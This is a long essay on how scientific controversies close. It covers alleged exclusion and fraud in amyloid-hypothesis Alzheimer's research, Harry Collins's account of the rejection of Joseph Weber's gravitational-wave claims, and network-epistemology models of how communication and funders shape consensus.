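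According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain. It forms sticky clumps, or plaques, between brain cells and sets off the damage that kills the cells. If that is right, preventing or clearing the plaques should slow the disease.

Scientists had good reasons to believe that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease. In 1906, Alois Alzheimer saw plaques in the brain of the first patient diagnosed with the disease. From the late 1980s, geneticists found mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before the age of 65. Mice engineered to carry one of these mutations developed plaques and memory loss, and partly recovered when researchers removed the amyloid.

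There were also reasons to doubt that plaques cause Alzheimer's. Inherited early-onset disease accounts for only about 5 per cent of cases, and some old people die with brains full of plaques but no dementia. Sceptics thought the plaques might instead result from the disease. Then one drug after another worked in mice but failed in patients. By 2022 many scientists had turned to studying problems inside brain cells, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022).

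### What the dissenters say

For a 2019 article in the health news outlet STAT, the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked outside the amyloid hypothesis. Some described the people who controlled the field as a "cabal". But Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members sincerely thought they were backing the surest route to a drug.

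Ruth Itzhaki, a neurobiologist at the University of Manchester, found herpes simplex virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's. About five journals rejected the paper before the *Journal of Medical Virology* accepted it. When she applied for a grant in 2010, a reviewer objected that few of her papers had appeared in the best journals. This is a neglected side of the Matthew effect, in which an early rejection becomes a reason for later ones.

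In 2004 Itzhaki applied for an Alzheimer's Association fellowship meant for research that challenges accepted views. One of four reviewers gave her top marks, another called the role of infections a fringe topic, and a third rated parts of the proposal as poor. She did not get the fellowship. That year she gave a ten-minute talk at the field's main annual conference. It was the only talk the organisers ever allowed her, though she applied every year.

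Rachael Neve co-led early work on APP, the gene for the protein from which amyloid is cut. She told Begley that an NIH official advised her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants from his institute. In a first-person account for the Good Science Project, Neve says her trouble began when her experiments showed that a different fragment of the same protein killed brain cells and that amyloid did not. She writes that she was more productive than ever but had to fight for grants and for space in the top journals, and she eventually left the field.

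Nikolaos Robakis of Mount Sinai in New York had also helped find the genetic evidence for amyloid, so he and Neve arguably belonged to the core set, Harry Collins's term for the few experts who settle a controversy. Robakis was sure that his criticism of the theory had cost him grants, though the NIH had funded him continuously. One of his postdoctoral researchers saw how badly his proposals fared and moved to a safer topic.

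Malú Tansey's experience looks more like deterrence. In 2002, in her first university talk as a junior academic, she described her work on brain inflammation, and a senior colleague stood up and said it had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She found this intimidating and later worked mainly on Parkinson's disease, though in 2019 she still had two grants to study inflammation in Alzheimer's.

Companies faced similar pressure. Daniel Alkon, who left the NIH to develop a drug that protects the connections between brain cells, said that one firm would consider the drug only if it was superb at stopping amyloid. A drug company scientist told Begley that an executive whose amyloid drug failed could say that the leading academics had recommended it, but one who had backed something else would take the blame.

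These accounts agree, and some rest on more than recollection, because Itzhaki showed Begley her reviewers' comments. But Begley sought out people outside the consensus, and many of them would have been turned down anyway, because most applications in the field fail. Their ideas may also have been weaker. Alkon's drug, for instance, had only so-so results in a small trial.

### Exclusion, honest error or fraud?

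Critics of the amyloid field make three charges, each of which could be true without the others. One is that supporters of the amyloid theory used their positions to deny rival ideas a fair hearing. A milder charge is that most experts made an honest mistake by putting too much faith in one explanation. The gravest is that faked results propped up the theory.

In the best-known estimate of how the money was divided, Raymond Tesi put the share spent on reducing amyloid in 2015 at 90 per cent of spending by the NIH, industry and private foundations. Tesi runs a company developing an anti-inflammatory drug for Alzheimer's and was raising money for this rival approach, so his figure is better treated as an informed guess. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether rival ideas were shut out or people were honestly mistaken, because people who sincerely believed in amyloid would have spent the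 money in much the same way.

Paul Aisen and Dennis Selkoe, two prominent amyloid researchers, denied that the field had excluded rival ideas. Aisen said reviewers had a duty to choose the most promising studies. Both blamed the NIH's small Alzheimer's research budget, which was $425 million in 2012 and had grown to $2.4 billion by 2019. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Milestones 2026* (2026) puts NIH spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias at more than $3.9 billion for 2026. A small budget explains why most proposals failed, but not why so much of the money went to one theory. Selkoe conceded that the field would be further ahead if it had done broader research.

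When grants are scarce, honest disagreement among reviewers can also come close to excluding rival ideas. Suppose a proposal needs the support of all four reviewers, who decide independently. If each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a typical amyloid proposal and a 50 per cent chance of supporting an equally good one on viruses, about 24 per cent of the amyloid proposals will get through, compared with about 6 per cent of the virus proposals.

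Testing for exclusion would require comparing proposals of similar quality, as the experiments on authors' names did with manuscripts. Without such a comparison, the most plausible explanation is that rival ideas struggled mainly because scientists sincerely believed the dominant one, and that some people with power over grants and papers also punished dissent. Selkoe's concession and the reviewers' comments on Itzhaki's work both fit this explanation.

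The charge of fraud is newer. Charles Piller, an investigative journalist at *Science*, published *Doctored* in 2025. In an extract, *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, he describes how a whistleblower with a background in dementia research alerted him in December 2021 to apparent misconduct.

Several of the accused have replied in comments collected on Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). One, a geneticist whom Piller names as a member of the cabal, accepts that the book describes a handful of cases of likely fraud, but says only one of them concerns amyloid. That case is a 2006 *Nature* paper by Sylvain Lesné of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, which reported that a particular form of amyloid was toxic to the brain. According to the geneticist, other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, specialists soon distrusted it, and the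 main reviews of the amyloid hypothesis did not cite it. He thinks the paper wasted several million dollars and some laboratories' time, but did not change the field's direction.

The geneticist has consulted for companies that make amyloid drugs, so he is hardly neutral. An editor at *Science* told one of Piller's critics, the neuroscientist Bart De Strooper, that nobody had successfully disputed the basic facts in Piller's stories. But De Strooper objected to generalizing from a few cases to a whole field, and he seems to be right about that. The genetic evidence came from many laboratories and doesn't depend on Lesné's paper.

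Twenty-five researchers, including Aisen, Selkoe and Tansey, made a similar argument in a letter to *The New York Times*, which did not reply. Tansey had told Begley about being intimidated by the field's orthodoxy, which is consistent with denying that its results were faked.

Defenders of amyloid also complain of rejection. *Nature* commissioned the geneticist's review of *Doctored*, then declined to print it because readers might see it as "blowback". He also says that most of his American colleagues are keeping quiet because they fear losing their jobs amid government cuts. Researchers on both sides feel shut out, which is a reason to be careful about treating a rejection as proof of a closed field.

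### Do the drugs work?

Regulators in the United States and several other countries have approved lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid, but their benefits are disputed. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of anti-amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, concludes that the antibodies have a trivial effect on memory, thinking and the severity of dementia after 18 months. About 119 in every 1,000 people taking them developed brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on a placebo.

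Many researchers objected that the Cochrane review pooled good drugs with bad ones. Only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab, and 12 tested drugs that had missed their main goals, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). The geneticist John Hardy argued in UK DRI's *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review* that the successful drugs remove amyloid from the brain and the unsuccessful ones do not. In July a group of scientists and clinicians repeated the complaint in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws* (2026) and urged Cochrane's editors to consider a formal response.

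The objection is strong, because an average over several failed drugs is poor evidence about two that may work. But Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at University College London, pointed out that even in individual trials the benefit was generally about 2 per cent of the tests' range, too small to meet accepted standards of clinical usefulness. The European and British medicines regulators still support using the two drugs to slow early disease. Britain's NICE, which advises on whether the health service should pay for treatments, is reconsidering them after their makers won appeals, Medical Brief reports.

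Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's effect may last for five years. The TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is testing whether treatment before symptoms appear delays the disease, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). If early treatment does delay it, the earlier drugs may have failed partly because patients received them too late.

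Rival targets are now getting serious trials too. In November 2026 researchers presented interim results for diranersen, which acts on tau, the other main protein associated with Alzheimer's. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that after 96 weeks, patients on the most promising dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who started on a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale, and larger trials have yet to confirm it.

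The case that the field should have spread its money more widely would be stronger if a tau drug succeeded and weaker if an amyloid drug did. Neither result would settle whether the field shut out rival ideas, because reviewers can treat rivals unfairly even when the theory they are defending turns out to be right.

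## How do small groups of experts settle a controversy, and what happens to the losers?

In highly specialised sciences, a dozen or so experts, many of them rivals, usually settle a dispute among themselves. In one of the best-documented cases, physicists had by 1975 rejected Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Far more sensitive detectors later showed they were right. But Harry Collins, the sociologist who followed the dispute, argues that failed replications alone could not have settled it. Weber went on winning grants and publishing for years, though other physicists largely ignored his later papers on the subject.

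### Rivals who judge one another

Collins began his fieldwork among the physicists in 1972, before anyone knew how their argument would end. The argument now has a clear outcome, unlike the amyloid dispute, so we can ask both how the experts reached their verdict and whether it was correct.

Collins described the core set in *The Place of the ‘Core-Set’ in Modern Science* (1981). *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) defines it as the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy. A core set often consists of about a dozen people or half a dozen research groups.

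The ties within an invisible college can outlast any particular question. People belong to a core set because they are working on the same disputed question. They may never have collaborated, and they may not even be on good terms. When the dispute ends, the core set dissolves and a more united "core group" takes over the subject.

Peter Kafka, a Munich physicist who doubted Weber's results, ran into him at a conference lunch in 1972. Weber introduced him to the table as "Peter Kafka who called me a fraud", but Kafka denied having called him that. Kafka told the story in an interview with Collins that appears in Cardiff University's *Webquote*.

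Members of a core set also referee one another. In the same interview, Kafka said that the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government funder, had asked him to review a confidential proposal by Rainer Weiss of MIT for a new kind of detector. Kafka gave copies to his colleagues in Munich, who were considering a similar instrument. He told Weiss he had done so and believed Weiss was very angry, but thought he had done nothing bad because science isn't secret. A rule against reviewing co-authors' proposals would not prevent this, because Kafka was a competitor.

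### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which alternately stretch and squeeze space as they pass. Weber, who taught electrical engineering at the University of Maryland, reasoned that if one antenna could pick up radio waves, another might pick up gravitational waves (Bartusiak 2000, *Bars and Measures*).

His antenna was an aluminium cylinder weighing about a ton, which he hung in a vacuum tank to protect it from outside vibrations. A gravitational wave of the right frequency, about 1,660 cycles a second, would set the cylinder ringing. Crystals around its middle turned the vibrations into electrical signals and could register a change in its length of about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, according to *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017). That is less than a tenth of the width of a proton.

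Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so Weber compared two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In 1969 he announced that both bars had responded together 17 times (*A brief history of gravitational wave research*, 2016).

Some matches will occur by chance. To estimate how many, physicists shift one bar's record in time, so that a wave could no longer produce a match, and count again. If the shifted records give about 100 matches, the count will typically vary by about 10, the square root of 100. A count of 130 in the unshifted records would be three standard deviations above the expected number, which would be hard to explain by chance.

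Weber's claim was surprising because he was seeing about 1,000 times more gravitational waves than general relativity led physicists to expect, according to Franklin (2010) in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. It was more believable at first because the signals seemed to peak every 24 hours, when the detector bars were facing the centre of the galaxy. But gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the peaks should have come every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

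Weber's work led twelve groups to run similar detectors between the 1960s and the 1980s, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs and James Levine and Richard Garwin at IBM were the first to report finding nothing. Garwin's detector recorded one pulse in six months, which was probably noise.

### The experimenters' regress

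Collins (1975) argued in *The Seven Sexes* that replication alone can rarely settle a controversy. Anyone can test a new thermometer in boiling water, because the right reading is already known. Physicists had no such check for a gravitational-wave detector. A good detector would find strong waves if they were reaching the Earth and nothing if they weren't. Physicists therefore needed to know whether the waves existed to tell which detectors were good, but they needed good detectors to find out whether the waves existed. Collins later named this circle the experimenters' regress.

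They also could not settle the matter by checking that everyone had followed the same instructions, because running a delicate experiment takes skills that nobody can fully write down, and the usual sign of having them is getting the right result. Weber made this argument himself in 1975, telling Collins that complex experiments rarely work when first switched on and that, in the prevailing atmosphere, people were unlikely to take the trouble to confirm his results.

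Several failures are more convincing than one only if they have different possible causes. Franklin counts six experiments that failed to find Weber's waves. If each had a 70 per cent chance of detecting real waves, and the laboratories' faults were unrelated, the chance that all six would miss them would be 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. But if all six analysed their data in the same way, and there was a 30 per cent chance that this method could not detect the waves, the chance that all six would miss them would be at least 30 per cent.

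*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a similar problem with successful replications. Scientists who confirm a finding usually set out to do so because they work close to the original researcher, which makes their agreement less independent. Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs, which helped them catch one another's mistakes but also made their results less independent.

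### How doubt became public certainty

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, asks how the dispute ended if neither side could prove that its detectors were the reliable ones. A physicist who found nothing could conclude either that there were no gravitational waves or that he lacked the skill to find them. In Collins's account, Garwin was the first to state unequivocally in print that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to prompt others to do the same.

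According to Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, a physicist named Douglass tried to repeat Weber's experiment, found that Weber had made a mistake, and told him. Weber considered a retraction but never made one. Douglass said this was why Garwin went public.

In June 1974, Douglass and Weber sat in the front row at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Garwin was due to speak. Garwin offered to sit down if either of them would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so he gave his talk, and he and Weber almost came to blows in the discussion afterwards.

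Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, concludes that the negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claim. Some scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Garwin's role is harder to measure than Collins's account suggests, because more negative results were arriving at the same time. Other scientists might have become blunter about Weber's claim without him, though perhaps later.

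### Did the evidence settle it?

Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, thinks physicists had ample reason to reject Weber's claim. He points out that the critics analysed their data with Weber's preferred method as well as their own, and still found nothing. This largely rules out the possibility that they all missed the waves because they shared one unsuitable method.

The critics also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and were able to detect them. Weber's method could not pick up such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. Weber had suggested that energy stored in a bar might amplify weak waves, so Ronald Drever's group tested that too. For two months they injected pulses too small to detect, and none became visible.

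Weber's data analysis had more embarrassing problems. He admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his bars. He also reported matches between recordings that two detectors had made four hours apart. Gravitational waves cross the Earth in a fraction of a second, so they could not have caused these matches.

Critics also suspected Weber of adjusting his threshold, the size a vibration had to reach before it counted. An analyst who tries ten unrelated thresholds on pure noise has about a one in five chance of finding at least one excess of two standard deviations. Real thresholds overlap, so the chance would be lower. Garwin and Levine showed in a computer simulation that choosing thresholds to maximise the result could produce a signal from noise, and Kafka showed the same with real data. Weber denied doing this.

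In notes on his book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins replies that the test pulses need not have ended the argument. Weber could have objected that an artificial pulse does not affect a bar the way a gravitational wave does, and Collins thinks this objection could have let Weber defend his case for longer. Collins also says that Franklin misreads him, because he never argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

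The four-hour mistake is the best answer to the regress, which arises when nobody knows the right result. Here everybody knew that recordings made four hours apart should show no matches beyond chance, yet Weber's method found some. This showed that his method could find signals where there were none, and nobody had to trust a rival's detector to see that. It did not prove that no waves were reaching Maryland.

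Franklin therefore seems right that the evidence justified the verdict. Collins's account of Garwin helps to explain when people began to state it openly, which the evidence alone does not explain.

### What happened to Weber

Weber continued to defend his result. In 1976 he and his colleagues published evidence that their signal appeared across a wide range of thresholds, so it could not depend on a lucky choice. In 1977 he added that he had taken no direct part in processing the data since 1972. Franklin found only seven citations of these two papers between 1977 and 1981, and no attempt in the citing papers to answer the new defence. Weber's 1970 paper has 149 citations, while the 1976 paper has 14, including three by Weber himself. Franklin suggests that checking the threshold argument may have required another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data, and he mentions nobody who did.

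Weber kept his funding longer than he kept other physicists' attention. His later papers acknowledge support from the NSF and several defence agencies. According to Inside Science, he lost his main funding in 1987, after Garwin had written letters. In *Surviving Closure*, Collins (2000) finds that the rejected line of research survived for a quarter of a century, at first with support from the same institutions and later from only slightly different ones. Weber could approach several agencies, so the physicists' consensus did not end his work at once. Someone who depended on a single funder might have had to stop much sooner.

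Weber could still publish on other subjects. In 1984 he proposed that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, while an existing detector used 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. Several theorists published objections, but a journal still printed his fuller results in 1988. One referee thought the effect seemed impossible but recommended publication because Weber had presented data, described his apparatus and calibrated it. Four groups looked for the effect between 1992 and 2006, and none found it.

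Weber's reputation partly explains this. Collins writes in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* that it twice led physicists to formally refute papers of his that they would otherwise have ignored. One was the neutrino work, and the other made a claim about the sensitivity of his bars that threatened the funding of the much more expensive Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). The Matthew effect can therefore help even a scientist who has lost an argument, since a less famous one might not have got a refutation. By 1996 Weber's reputation no longer had this effect, and physicists ignored his new paper on gravitational waves.

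His early work is still respected. The American Astronomical Society gives an annual instrumentation award in his name, and one of his bars is on display at a LIGO site.

### Papers that nobody reads

In 2010, a university physicist sent Collins a published paper arguing that LIGO could not work. Collins forwarded it to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists, and ten replied. None had heard of the paper or intended to study it. Only one had heard of the author, who had posted more than 50 papers on the physicists' main preprint server.

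Only one respondent said he could dismiss the paper at once on purely technical grounds. Others judged it partly by its obscure journal, its many self-citations and its revival of old objections to relativity. Some admitted that they might miss an unknown Einstein this way. But they had little time, and one had about 800 unread papers on his computer that he considered good.

Readers cannot see this kind of neglect in the literature. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, told parliament that many scientific papers described the HIV drug AZT as dangerous, and urged members to read them on the internet. By then, experts almost all agreed on giving the drug for a short time to stop mothers infecting their babies. Collins argues that someone who only read the papers could not have known this, because experts learn which work to take seriously by talking to one another.

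### Why outsiders are more certain

Outsiders who rely on summaries tend to think a question is more settled than it is. Collins calls this "distance lends enchantment". Collins and Evans give two reasons. Members of a core set keep hearing their opponents' arguments, while other scientists learn about the dispute from colleagues and journals that simplify it. Outsiders also often have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to fund a project, and once they have acted, the remaining doubts become harder to sustain.

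A verdict can also affect research beyond the claim that experts examined. Weiss, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on LIGO, wrote in a 1976 letter to the NSF that students and much of the physics faculty thought gravitation research too hard and unprofitable. He had seriously considered returning his grant and leaving the subject. However, he did not blame Weber's failure for this, and he thought his first NSF application had probably failed partly because Weber's kind of detector still looked promising.

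### The waves arrive

On 14 September 2015, LIGO detected gravitational waves. Its detectors use lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms and can register changes of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Collins, who was reading the scientists' emails, first assumed the signal was a false alarm, but three days later he was convinced it was real.

The detection supports the 1975 verdict. Gravitational waves are detectable, as Weber believed, but he had not detected them. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that laser detectors far more sensitive than his bars recorded no events as large as those he had claimed.

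It was also a social achievement. Physicists had rejected about half a dozen earlier claims from detectors more sensitive than Weber's. This time, Collins told Physics Today in *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, some people tried to cast doubt on the scientists' competence but failed.

LIGO's scientists had prepared for such doubts. The LIGO talk *Joe Weber and the “original sin” of gravitational wave detection* (2014), given the year before the discovery, pointed out that no independent network of similar detectors existed to check a discovery. It recommended sharing data and analysing them blind, which means fixing the method before seeing the result. This prevents the threshold-picking that critics had accused Weber of. Twice before the discovery, a few people had also secretly added fake signals to the data to test whether their colleagues would find them and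 how they would interpret them.

Collins wants to find out how physicists came to believe in the waves, so he does not explain their agreement by saying that the waves are real. He treats this as a rule of method and accepts that nature may still determine what scientists conclude in the long run. Although LIGO did work, people still had to agree that it did.

### When is it right to stop arguing?

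Physicists in 1975 did not have the 2015 results, so the table lists signs that were available much earlier and shows how well the rejection of Weber's claim meets them.

| Sign of sound closure | Weber's waves |
|---|---|
| Critics have tried the claimant's own method | Yes, on their own data |
| The method has faced tests with a known answer | Yes, and Weber's failed |
| The critics' results are independent | Partly, as they shared data and programs |
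| Someone has answered the claimant's best reply | No, the 1976 defence went unanswered |
| The verdict goes no further than the evidence | Mostly, as other searches continued |

The first two signs deserve the most weight because they address the regress directly. The unanswered defence is a fault, but it probably does not make the closure premature, because a faulty method can also produce a signal that appears at many thresholds.

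Another good sign is that leading participants change their minds. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, describes a dispute that began in the 1830s, when Henry De la Beche reported finding fossils typical of coal-bearing rocks in much older strata. About a dozen leading geologists argued over it for roughly eight years. Letters and notebooks show that they repeatedly changed position as they heard new arguments or saw new evidence.

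The geologists eventually agreed that there had been a distinct Devonian period in the Earth's history, an answer neither side had foreseen. Two marginal figures, who disagreed with each other, held out. The agreement still holds. Because neither side's original view won, the outcome is harder to explain as a victory for the more powerful side.

Near-unanimity and falling citations are weaker signs that experts have examined a claim and found it wrong, because both can also occur when experts have merely stopped reading its author.

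## What do models of scientific networks show about agreement, diversity and funders?

In computer models, researchers who reason well and report honestly can still agree on the wrong answer, and a funder can push them towards it without corrupting anyone. In the best-known model, groups that communicate less agree more slowly but are more often right, though only when the question is hard to settle. These results show what could happen in a scientific field, but there is much less evidence about how often it does.

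These models come from network epistemology, which uses mathematics and simulation to study how the pattern of communication among researchers affects what they come to believe. In a simulation, a modeller can change the funder and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with the real history of a field such as Alzheimer's research.

### A choice between two treatments

Most of this work builds on a 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied to science. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one. In the usual version, the old treatment works half the time. The new one works slightly more or less often, and nobody knows which.

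Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, those who are more than 50 per cent confident try it on a fixed number of patients, and the rest use the old one. Researchers then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule. A run ends when nobody uses the new treatment or everybody is almost certain it is better.

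Suppose the new treatment cures either 60 or 40 per cent of patients. Each cure then multiplies the odds that it is the better treatment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After *k* cures in *n* patients,

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(2*k* − *n*).

Four cures in ten patients therefore multiply the odds by 1.5⁻², or 0.44. Someone who was 69 per cent confident, with odds of about 2.25 to 1, is now at even odds, and anyone who was less confident drops the treatment. Even if the treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, about one ten-patient trial in six will produce four cures or fewer.

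Wrongly dropping the new treatment is a worse mistake than wrongly adopting it, because a group that adopts a bad treatment goes on collecting evidence against it. Only people who use the treatment learn anything about it, so a group that abandons a good one never discovers its mistake.

Zollman illustrates this with four researchers whose confidence in the new treatment is 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. The last two try it, and each gets a mildly discouraging result that divides the odds by 1.5. Once all four have heard both results, even the most confident is down to 46 per cent, and the group gives up the better treatment. If the most confident researcher had heard only her own result, she would still have been 56 per cent confident and would have run another trial.

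### Why a ring can beat a crowd

In a fully connected group, everyone hears each result at once. In a ring, each researcher is linked to two neighbours, so a misleading result at first reaches only three people, including the one who produced it. Zollman compared these two networks with a "wheel", a ring with one member linked to everybody. Over 10,000 runs, the ring settled on the better treatment most often but was the slowest, while the fully connected group did so least often but was the fastest.

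This is surprising because each member of a fully connected group sees more evidence. If ten researchers each give ten patients a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time, the chance of more failures than cures among all hundred patients is less than 2 per cent. A researcher in a ring sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, and the chance of more failures than cures among those thirty patients is about 10 per cent. Each member of the ring is therefore more likely to be misled in any given round.

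But they are rarely all misled together. If every set of three neighbours saw more failures than cures, the whole group must have had more failures than cures, so a fully connected group would have been misled too. However, the hundred patients can include more failures than cures overall while one set of thirty includes more cures, and the researchers who see that set will carry on testing.

Bala and Goyal had found something similar for an infinite line of people who each hear from their two neighbours. Under mild assumptions, the people always find the better option. Adding a "royal family", a few people whom everyone watches, removes that guarantee.

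Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six researchers to test whether famous figures make a network less reliable. The share of possible links that existed was the best predictor of reliability, and networks with fewer links tended to be more reliable. It made no difference whether some researchers had many more links than others. In the model, a central figure like one of Crane's eight high producers does harm only by adding links, so that more researchers see the same results.

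Zollman's 2010 paper gave a more general explanation. A group does best if its members disagree for a while before they settle, which he called transient diversity. Either sparse links or stubborn researchers can produce this, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that in Zollman's simulations the two together kept the group divided indefinitely.

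### Only for hard questions

Zollman made the choice extremely hard by having the old treatment work 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Even a trial with 1,000 patients will make the new treatment look worse about 46 per cent of the time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran the model with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it had vanished by 52.5 per cent. At that rate only about one trial in twenty is misleading, so nearly every group finds the better treatment however its members communicate. Zollman had written that the networks ranked the same at any setting. He may be technically right, because Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the fully connected group win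 in this model, but the difference was often too small to detect.

The ring's advantage also shrinks in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, the fully connected group got the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, against 20 for the fully connected group, and few people would accept that delay for an extra 0.88 percentage points of accuracy.

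Sparse communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the options are almost equally good. Small fields have few researchers by definition and often little data per researcher, so the result may matter more for them than for science in general.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that even then, withholding data is an odd remedy, because data are scarcest in these cases. They prefer to have some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or to set a standard for how much evidence a group needs before it gives up on a theory. Either would let everyone see all the data. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do so often enough, fully connected groups do better than rings.

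These models are therefore a better argument for funding some unpopular research than for keeping researchers apart.

### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

The researchers in these models all have equal resources. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, added a company that decides whom to fund. They based their model on a medical disaster.

An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s some cardiologists thought drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, was cautious about it. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, which took days or weeks.

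Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. Morganroth published prolifically, and the companies arranged for him to chair their conference on how the American regulator should evaluate these drugs. Yet he had held the same views before he took their money. Robert Winkle had been equally enthusiastic about the drugs and also had company funding, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. In 1989 a large trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many researchers whom industry had funded played leading roles in the trial, which suggests that they were honest.

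In Holman and Bruner's simulations, 20 researchers test a drug that is slightly worse than no treatment. Each has a method of measuring success that may make the drug look better or worse than it is, and nobody changes method because of money. A company funds researchers whose methods overrate the drug by more than a set amount, and the money lets them run more trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves the field, and the replacement learns a method from one of those who remain. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be the teacher.

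Suppose, as a rough example, that five of the 20 have methods that favour the drug, and everyone runs 75 trials a round. The five produce 25 per cent of the results and train about 25 per cent of newcomers. If the company pays each of them to run another 100 trials, both shares rise to about 44 per cent. As more newcomers learn the favourable methods, the company has more people to fund.

In the simulations, even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to reach the right conclusion, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. If everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to select, so its money made no difference.

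An independent public funder can make matters worse. When Holman and Bruner added one to their model that supported the most productive researchers, it gave extra money to people who were productive partly because the company had funded them, so cumulative advantage passed from one funder to another. A public funder that ignored company-funded work when judging applicants helped, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers often fail to disclose who funded which work.

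They also object that the company in this model knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. In their own version, the company had to learn whom to back from researchers' results, but it still moved the group to the wrong conclusion. A second funder that chose projects at random seemed to counteract the company effectively. This argument for lotteries differs from the ones about luck and fairness near a funding line because it is based on preventing anyone from influencing which methods get the money.

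### Two kinds of diversity

In both models of company funding, the more the researchers' methods vary, the easier the group is to mislead. Zollman seems to have found the opposite, but his researchers disagree only about which treatment is better, and they all measure this in the same way. Holman and Bruner's researchers use different methods, some of which would give the wrong answer however many patients they treated.

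Scientists in a field can therefore want a range of opinions and still want to agree on how to measure success. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for approving new drugs limit industry's influence because they limit diversity in how success is measured. If a regulator insists on counting deaths, for instance, a company gains less by funding researchers who measure heartbeats instead. But the shared standard may be wrong, and then nobody is using a better one. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* reports simulations in which, under certain conditions, moderate differences in how scientists evaluate theories led to better results than uniform standards did.

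Holman and Bruner's most doubtful assumption is that funding makes researchers much more productive. The evidence on grants suggests that it does so mainly where there is little other money, so a funder's choice of whom to support should have the most influence where researchers depend on that funder.

A foundation that has nothing to sell, but sincerely thinks one method is best and funds it, will also increase that method's share of results and newcomers. This will bring the field to the truth sooner if the foundation is right, but if it is wrong, its grantees' growing output and influence will still look like evidence that it was right.

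### Misleading people with true results

A funder can also influence what other people hear about research without interfering in the research itself. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to smoking.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this selective sharing. They added policy makers to Zollman's model. The policy makers do no research but revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the scientists do. Each round, a propagandist picks out the scientists' results that happen to support the wrong conclusion and sends only those, unaltered, to the policy makers. In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the right conclusion while the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one.

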